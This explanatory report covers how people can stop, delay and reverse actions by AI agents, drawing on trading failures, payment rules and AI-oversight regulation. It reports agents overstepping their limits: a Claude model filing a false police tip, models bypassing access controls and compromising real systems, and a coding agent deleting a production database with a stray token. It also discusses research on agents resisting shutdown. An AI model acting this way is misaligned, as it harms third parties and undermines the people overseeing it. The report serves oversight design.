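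An alarm on the rate of payments would miss an error like the faulty stock count that led the agent to order 40 kettles every two hours all weekend. The shop needs a second alarm that compares orders with sales to catch that. It also needs a way to detect when an alarm has stopped working, because a crashed alarm sends no alerts, just like one that has found no problems.

The manager takes time to decide because they don't want to stop an agent that is working properly. But suppose a needless stop costs the shop $300 in delays and staff time, while eight minutes of checking during a real fault costs $24,000. Stopping first is then cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1 percent. The owner can work this out in advance and let whoever is on duty stop the agent without phoning anyone.

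An always-on agent wakes for each new event, so ending its current run does not prevent the next one. The manager also has to cancel scheduled tasks and queued payments, and stop any helper agents. Cancelling the payment key blocks payments from all of these, but it does not cut off access to the mailbox or the website.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading provides the longest record of people trying to stop fast software that moves money. Its best-documented failure happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

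Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight did not require a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag started Power Peg on that server, and it kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders.

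Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Between 8:01 and the open, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to find the problem after the market opened.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

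Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

After about 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault ran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

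The order does not break down the 45 minutes. But senior staff saw the position at the opening, so staff probably spent most of the time looking for the cause, which they did not need to know to disconnect the router.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Knight's losses came from a fault in one firm's software, but most of the programs involved in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 were working as their owners had designed them. US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described the crash in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

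At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now. The company's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

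At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. That was long enough for buyers to return, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The exchange did not have to identify who was responsible before it paused trading.

Individual shares had no such pause, and their prices kept falling. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved sharply so that staff could check the data. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares then sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

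How much the fund company's sale contributed remains disputed. In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had been placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

### What regulators required

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have an obviously wrong price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

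European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders at every exchange. Firms must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, and their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

A third group of rules halts trading for everyone. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close until the next day. In 2010 the first halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, so the flash crash, a fall of about 9 percent, did not trigger it. Exchanges now also pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price leaves a set range.

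Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight when its router failed. The SEC found that when Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also reacted too narrowly to earlier mistakes. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices. It added safeguards to that system but did not consider whether other systems could send wrong orders.

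### How far the comparison with trading goes

The shop could copy several of these safeguards. Like Knight's router, its agent can repeat a fault faster than people can diagnose it, so the manager should be ready to disconnect the agent before knowing what is wrong.

A trading order is easier to check than a written message. It states what to buy, how many and at what price, so ordinary software can recognise an order that is far too large, but similar software can't tell whether a notice about an unsafe kettle is true. Exchanges also know which firm sent each order, while the websites an agent visits may not be able to distinguish it from a person. Finally, a firm can cancel an unfilled order because it waits at the exchange until someone accepts it, whereas an email is delivered without such a wait.

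Neither kind of control over a single agent is enough to control a market of agents. Suppose the purchasing agents of 500 shops read the same report that kettles will soon be scarce, and each orders 200 extra. Each order is within its shop's limits and would seem sensible to a manager who checked it. But together the agents have ordered 100,000 kettles, which may cause the shortage they were preparing for. If the price rises and the agents treat that as more evidence of scarcity, they will order more, much as the fund company's program sold faster because trading volume had risen.

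Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the agents' effects on a whole market depend less on how intelligent each model is than on how similar the agents are, how directly their decisions lead to trades, how many rely on the same suppliers, and how much supervisors can see. The paper's model is simplified, and its data test only a small part of it. But the flash crash fits the argument, since firms with similar rules all withdrew at once. An exchange can pause all trading on it, but nobody can do the same for online purchases of goods such as kettles.

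### The false police tip

A harmful action can take much longer to notice when it doesn't move any money. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Anthropic had the model invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit forms. One page had a police tip form, and the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

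The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The spam filter prevented the harm here, but a more convincing tip might have passed it.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported that the cases it found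 had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that when a model could not complete its task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

These cases followed more serious ones that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation.

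Even a deliberate search for such incidents can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, staff discovered that the search had left out some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no others as severe. Reviewing those 9.2 million by hand, at two minutes each, would take more than 300,000 hours, so people can hardly search at this scale without AI.

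After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case the company had described. This is weak evidence that the tools would block future cases, because Anthropic already knew what they had to catch. The police had only Anthropic's own search to rely on. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but called for independent verification.

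### Who can stop the agent

Anthropic could cut off its test agents because it was their user, deployer and model provider all at once. In the shop, different parties hold different stops:

| Who stops the agent | How | What can continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the manager) | Presses stop in the agent's software | Scheduled tasks and helper agents, unless the software ends them too | Someone has to be watching |
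| Deployer (the shop) | Cancels the agent's passwords and keys | Planning and drafting, which change nothing outside | The shop may have forgotten a key |
| Model provider | Refuses the agent's requests or ends its task | Payments already sent, and any agent using another company's model | The provider may not know what the shop authorised |
| Bank or payment network | Declines payments or freezes the account | Emails, posts and anything else that is free | The bank may also block payments by staff |

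The deployer's stop is usually the best one to prepare first, because it reaches every system on the shop's list and doesn't depend on another company. The provider's stop is faster if the provider recognises the problem itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check, built for the company's own tests, that looks for models trying to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Doing this for customers would be harder, because a request that would be alarming in a sealed test may be an ordinary part of a customer's work.

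The payment network could stop an agent when its deployer can't or won't stop it. Denton proposes this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff give their own views. An agent may run on several cloud services in several countries, so there may be no single machine to switch off. But payments mostly pass through a small number of banks and card networks, which already have to watch for money laundering and can block a transaction. Withdrawing an agent's access to them could therefore serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

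Regulators could make this possible without restricting people's own accounts by treating agents' accounts separately. Denton suggests they might require agents' wallets to be registered, limit what and how much an agent can buy, refer unusual payments to a person for review, and prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency. A central bank might hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk while consumer regulators keep the register, or a new authority could do both. An agent could hold cryptocurrency instead, but it would still need an exchange to convert it into ordinary money, and regulators could monitor the exchanges.

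Denton goes too far, however, in claiming that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. None of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October required a payment. The proposal would work well for an agent that buys things or hires people, but hardly at all for one that sends false tips. It also depends on knowing which accounts belong to agents.

### How a sudden stop can do harm

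Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave its user worse off. Suppose a shop's agent cancels an order for boxes because it has found a better price, and the manager stops it before it places the new order. The shop then has no boxes on the way. Or if the manager stops the agent after it pays a supplier but before it records the payment, it may pay again when it restarts.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares, which it had to sell at a loss.

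If people can see a halt coming, they may rush to act before it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. The regulator then suspended the rule, saying that investors had hurried to sell as prices approached the threshold.

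The shop can reduce these problems by preparing two kinds of stop. With a gradual stop, the agent finishes its current step, records its progress, and starts nothing new. With an immediate stop, the gateway blocks everything the agent tries to do. An immediate stop is right for a fault that costs $3,000 a minute, even if it leaves an order half finished. A gradual stop is better when the manager only wants to install an update or look into an odd but harmless email.

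### Whether an agent will accept being stopped

A gradual stop relies on the agent to cooperate. An agent that learns from rewards might learn to avoid interruptions, because they prevent it from earning more. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), using the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying earns more reward, but whenever it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even when the weather is fine.

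Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. Whether this holds depends on how the agent learns. Two common methods estimate the value, *Q*, of taking an action in a given situation. After each action, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* among the possible next actions)

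Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (the *Q* of the next action actually taken)

Here *r* is the reward just received and *γ* is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the robot to go indoors, Sarsa includes that forced action in its estimate, which lowers the value it assigns to going outside. Q-learning ignores the forced action and bases its estimate on the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, although a small change to Sarsa makes it so.

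The proof concerns what the agent learns in the long run, and it requires the agent to keep trying all its options. Interruptions therefore can't always succeed at first, which is awkward for a safety device, though their chance of success can rise towards certainty over time. The proof also leaves open whether an agent that already understands what an off-switch does would have an incentive to keep it working.

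Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues addressed that question in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot wants whatever its human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If *U* is the value of the action to the human, and switching off is worth zero, a human who always chooses correctly makes waiting at least as good as the alternatives:

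E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks an order has a 90 percent chance of earning the shop $50 and a 10 percent chance of losing it $300. Acting at once is worth $15 on average (0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $300), and switching off is worth nothing. If the manager would stop every bad order and no good ones, waiting is worth $45, so the agent has a reason not to disable the off-switch.

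An agent gains from waiting for a human's decision only if it is uncertain whether the human would want the action and the human's decision is reliable enough. Suppose a tired clerk refuses 13.6 percent of bad orders, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, and also refuses one good order in ten. Waiting is then worth about $14.58 to the shop, slightly less than ignoring the clerk.

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that if developers give an agent mistaken beliefs about human preferences, it can become wrongly confident and disregard an instruction to shut down. The argument for waiting therefore fails in some of the cases where people most need the off switch.

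Developers do not build today's language-model agents to follow either theory, and in some tests such models have interfered with their own shutdown. The shop can ask its agent to stop and let it finish a step, but if it doesn't stop within, say, a minute, the gateway should cancel the agent's keys.

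## Delaying and reversing actions

Cancelling the purchasing agent's keys prevents its next action but does not undo the payments it has already made or the notices it has published. A slow reviewer matters less if the shop can reverse these actions. Suppose the agent puts the wrong price on a kettle at 2 a.m., and the manager corrects it at nine, before anyone has visited the page. The manager had seven hours to review a change the agent made in a second, and the result is the same as if the manager had refused it beforehand.

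Reversing an action works only if someone notices the mistake and completes the reversal in time. Even then, how long it takes to stop the agent matters, because harm can build up in the meantime. If 30 customers buy the kettle overnight, restoring the page does not undo their orders.

### What counts as undoing

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that change course during a task, calls an action *a* reversible if a second action, *a*⁻¹, cancels it exactly:

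exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id

Here "exec" means carrying out an action and "id" means that nothing has changed overall. *Revisable by Design* calls an action compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can produce an acceptable result. An action is irreversible if even such a result is impossible or far too expensive to produce.

Restoring the shop's stock records from a backup can fully reverse a change to them. A refund or a correction only compensates the customer, who has still gone to the trouble of returning the goods or read the first message. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, deleting the email from the shop's mailbox does not remove the stranger's copy.

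In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for true reversal: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. They classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they judged that only 31 allow exact restoration and 115 are irreversible. These are draft judgments made with AI help. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI help, only 75 matched, and most of the others were more pessimistic.

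Rolling back an agent's software does not return money the agent has spent. If a manager rewinds a purchasing agent to a point before it paid an invoice, the agent loses its record of the payment and may pay again. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that agents working through ordinary on-screen interfaces have every step that a rollback cannot undo marked, to avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

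For tasks with several steps, some researchers borrow the "saga", a database method that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. Suppose the agent cancels an order for boxes and places a new one elsewhere. If the task then failed, the agent would cancel the new order and then reinstate the old one. Reinstating the old order could fail, because the first supplier may have sold the boxes.

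Most agents have no way to roll back their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that undoing effects on outside systems was rarer still. When an agent acts, it has to record what a reversal would need. If it overwrites a price without saving the old one, nobody can restore the old price from the agent's records.

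### How payment routes compare

The shop's chance of recovering a payment depends heavily on how the agent sent it:

| Route | Time to settle | What the payer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment to a merchant | Usually a few days, although approval takes seconds | Dispute it through the card network, often for up to about 120 days |
| Ordinary US bank transfer (ACH) | Same day to about two banking days | Reverse it within five banking days, but only for certain errors |
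| US share trade | One business day | Ask the exchange to cancel a trade at a clearly wrong price, normally within 30 minutes |
| US instant payment (FedNow) | Seconds | Ask for the money back, normally within 60 days |
| Bitcoin transfer | About an hour for the usual six confirmations | Ask the recipient to send it back |

The fastest ways to send money tend to be the hardest to reverse, because the recipient can spend it before anyone notices a mistake. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions* on FedNow, its instant payment service, explains that banks must make the funds available to the recipient immediately, at any hour. But Bitcoin is slower than FedNow and still harder to reverse, since no bank or other institution can return the money.

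A long deadline does not mean recovery is likely. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the sender's bank can only request a return, and the receiving bank may return all, part or none of the money. The receiving bank should answer by midnight on the next business day, but may take ten business days if it needs to investigate. Neither FedNow nor RTP, the other US instant network, supports reversals, and both carry payments of up to $10 million, according to Lead Bank, which offers payments over both.

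Under Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, a payer can reverse an ACH payment that is a duplicate or has the wrong recipient, amount or date. The shop could therefore reverse a $30,000 payment made on a $300 invoice, but not a correct payment for boxes it later found it didn't need. Even a permitted reversal may recover nothing if the recipient has emptied the account.

Cards offer the most protection, partly because banks and payment companies vet merchants before letting them accept cards. But KPMG expects agents to strain the dispute process, because a customer may dispute a purchase that their agent had permission to make. The shop could still have its agent pay unfamiliar suppliers by card and keep bank transfers for established ones, although some suppliers will refuse cards or charge extra for them.

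### The deleted rental records

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The company's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also permitted deletion.

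PocketOS's regular backups were in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS got its data back only because its hosting provider, Railway, had another copy. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site and that the agent's command did not destroy them. Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by Monday 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

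Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent used the API, where deletion was immediate. The forum thread *Postgress volume lost* shows that, less than two weeks earlier, a Railway employee had told another customer that such a deletion was permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

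That protection does not cover every kind of deletion. Another customer, docrocket-mad, later asked Railway for a similar recovery in the forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. This time a command inside the database had erased the data but left the volume intact. According to the accepted reply, Railway could not undo individual database commands, so the customer needed their own backup.

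### Keeping actions reversible

The shop can prepare for mistakes like these in several ways:

- **Drafts:** the agent writes a safety notice, but only a person can publish it.
- **Staged changes:** the website collects the agent's price changes and shows them beside the old prices. Nothing changes for customers until someone applies the batch.
- **Holding periods:** a deletion or payment takes effect only after a delay, during which a person can cancel it.
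- **Escrow:** a third party keeps the payment until the shop confirms that the goods have arrived. This helps if a supplier never delivers, but not if the agent ordered the wrong thing.
- **Versioned data:** the database keeps its earlier states. Railway offers a version of this that can restore a database to any moment in the archived period, which helps when a mistake happens between backups.
- **Protected backups:** a copy sits in a separate account whose password the agent does not have, in storage that refuses all deletions for, say, 30 days.

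A holding period has to be longer than the time staff may be away. If the agent deleted the shop's product pages at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay would end at six on Sunday, 15 hours before anyone returned to work.

### Holding payments to new payees

Suppose the shop lets its agent pay suppliers that are not on the confirmed list, but holds each payment to a new account for four hours. The agent makes six such payments a day, spread evenly around the clock, averaging $300. Five percent are mistaken or fraudulent. The shop uses instant payments, so it recovers nothing once they go out.

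The software lists the held payments in a digest, which the manager reads at 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays. The manager catches 60 percent of the bad payments, so reading about a payment prevents $9 in losses on average and takes $2 worth of the manager's time. Each hour of delay costs the shop 25 cents per payment in late goods and missed offers.

The manager can stop only payments that the agent requests between 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a weekday. A payment requested at 11 p.m. leaves at 3 a.m., when nobody is reading the digest, so the hold delays the payment without giving anyone a real chance to stop it. From Friday evening to Monday morning, 15 payments totaling $4,500 go out this way, with an expected loss of $225.

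The shop could instead hold each payment until the manager has read about it, however long that takes. Over a week, the two rules compare as follows:

| | Release after four hours | Release once the manager has read it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments read before release | 15 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| Loss prevented | $135 | $378 |
| Cost of reading | $30 | $84 |
| Cost of delay | $42 | $165 |
| Net benefit | $63 | $129 |

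Waiting for the manager is worth about twice as much here, even though some payments wait all weekend. But if delay cost more than about 38 cents an hour, releasing payments after four hours would be better. The shop could therefore use the timed release for goods that are about to sell out and make all other payments wait for the manager.

Banks already delay some payments to guard against fraud. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) reports that British banks can delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In Singapore, a first transfer to a new payee triggers a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours. The Reserve Bank of India proposed a one-hour delay for many transfers of ₹10,000 or more. Transfers above that amount made up about 45 percent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 percent of the money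 lost, so a threshold can exempt many small payments without giving up much protection.

The bank also saw a weakness in letting customers exempt a payee from the delay, because a fraudster could persuade them to do so. Hidden instructions in an invoice might likewise lead an agent to exempt a payee, so only the manager should be able to grant exemptions.

In November, the bank dropped the compulsory delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Its new draft would let customers choose a trusted person to approve large transfers, and the bank would cancel any that this person did not approve within an hour. The rules would take effect in July 2027, according to MK's *RBI draft*. Cancelling by default avoids the problem of the unread digest, but with a four-hour limit the shop would cancel 27 of its 42 weekly payments to new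 payees, nearly all of them genuine.

### When others have already acted

The longer a mistake stands, the more people rely on it. Suppose the agent prices a $40 kettle at $4 and 30 customers buy one before morning. Honouring the orders costs the shop $1,080. Cancelling them costs the shop less, but a customer may have passed up another offer in the meantime.

Careless restoration can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file, added a later edit to a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the versions removed only the first edit, but when both edits changed the same line, it left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted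 a row someone had since added. These were small tests with one change at a time, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

PocketOS faced a similar problem. It ran on the three-month-old copy over the weekend, so replacing that copy with the recovered database would have erased any bookings made since Saturday.

Reversing a payment can harm the recipient. If a supplier ships boxes because a shop's payment has arrived, and the shop then reverses the payment, the supplier has neither the boxes nor the money. Nacha's rules restrict reversals for this reason, and the receiving bank can send back an improper one. Final payments are also useful because a supplier can trust them and ship at once.

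Cancelling trades can have the same effect. Exchanges cancelled some trades after the flash crash. Someone who had bought shares in one of those trades and resold them at a normal price could have lost the purchase but still owed the shares to the new buyer.

An agent that can reverse its own actions can do so by mistake. For example, it could cancel a week of genuine orders because it misread one complaint. A shop could let its agent restore a web page by itself, but have a person approve any reversal that takes money or goods from someone else.

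## Assigning responsibility under law and financial rules

A rule that a person must approve certain reversals is useless if nobody knows which person. The shop has the same problem with every other control, so it should write down who performs each duty, what power that person needs, and who answers for it if the duty goes undone:

| Duty | Who performs it | Power they need | Who answers for it |
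|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the list of connections up to date | Contractor | Access to the settings of every outside system | Purchasing manager |
| Set and change limits | Purchasing manager | Control of the gateway; the owner must agree to any increase | Owner |
| Answer approval requests | Clerk on duty | Time to check, and permission to refuse or phone a supplier | Purchasing manager |
| Watch the alarms and stop the agent | Clerk on duty, with a deputy on call at night | Permission to cancel the agent's keys without asking anyone | Owner |
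| Reverse payments and posts | Bookkeeper | Log-ins for the bank and the website | Purchasing manager |
| Check that the controls work | Outside accountant | The agent's log and the bank's records | Owner |

The accountant is there because people who build a system tend to defend it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests that staff who did not help design an AI system should monitor it. JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, told the FSB that firms should also be able to tell an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software, which is another reason to give the shop's agent its own log-in.

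The law can require some of these duties, but most of the rules below apply to banks, other financial firms and the companies that supply agents. They would affect an online shop mostly through its contracts.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

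- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who is not allowed to contact suppliers would probably lack the authority.

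Awareness of automation bias may not help much, because people can know that a system makes mistakes and still overlook them.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission then proposed amendments, the AI Omnibus, which the law firm Linklaters describes as delaying the rules to December 2027. The European Parliament and the member states backed fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. On that timetable, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

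Even then, it may not cover many general-purpose agents, because a system's risk category depends mainly on its intended purpose. The listed uses include screening job applicants, deciding school admissions, assessing creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not buying household goods or trading shares. Because the list is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, an agent that ranks three applicants for a weekend job can be high-risk even though one that spends $45,000 a day is not.

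A deployer can bring an agent into the high-risk category by changing its purpose. If the shop told its purchasing agent to shortlist applicants for the clerk's job, the agent could become high-risk, and the shop might take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act, such as documenting their models, but these do not require a person to be in charge of each agent a customer builds.

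### From the FSB's draft to its final guidance

The FSB's guidance deals with agents more directly. The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026, with 12 recommended practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The practices are voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) explains, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

The June draft already suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. For agents that move money, it suggested approval by one or two people above a certain value, no direct access to payment systems, and a record of every transaction. After consultation, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents, according to Reuters' account in The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026):

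| Subject | June draft | October final |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | At "appropriate checkpoints", such as high-risk actions or steps outside its original task | Firms should set clear triggers based on risk |
| How much oversight | Enough for the use's importance, risk, autonomy and complexity | More intensive for higher-risk uses |
| How to think of agents | Adapt staff controls to treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that they do not reason like humans and may interpret goals unexpectedly |

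Dropping the term "synthetic employees" was sensible. Some staff controls do suit agents, such as giving each one its own log-in and cancelling that log-in when the work ends. But managers also rely on employees to notice when an instruction makes no sense, and to worry about losing their jobs. A purchasing agent told to keep every product in stock may order 1,280 kettles because a database shows zero, when most employees would have checked the warehouse first. The term could also lead readers to think that the agent itself is answerable for a mistake, although it cannot repay a loss or lose a licence.

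The draft also acknowledges that people cannot monitor every decision in real time as agent use grows. It lists six forms of human oversight, from approval of every decision to a "kill switch" and a right of appeal for customers. Under "human-in-command", the form meant for highly autonomous systems, people decide how much autonomy an agent gets and set its boundaries. Under "AI-in-the-loop", an AI system watches for problems and people respond to its alerts. In some cases, monitoring may have to be continuous or done by AI, but the firm and the individuals in charge remain accountable.

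The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes one of the FSB's examples, a bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's fraud team approves each one before it takes effect. The team could not examine every signal, but it can read the rules that determine how signals are handled. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20 percent in a year, partly because of the system, though this does not show how many bad rules the reviewers caught. Some members of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, are trying a similar idea on a smaller scale by experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge".

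The FSB's draft treats human oversight as meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who approve everything. Investigators would have to measure the share of problems that reviewers catch as well as their approval rate.

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that a voluntary menu of practices could validate whatever firms were already doing. These firms have a commercial reason to move quickly. The final version is still voluntary, so the objection still applies unless national regulators make the practices mandatory.

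### What the Financial Conduct Authority expects

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' treatment of customers, set out its expectations for agents on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. These expectations cover technology providers and social media platforms as well as the firms the FCA already regulates.

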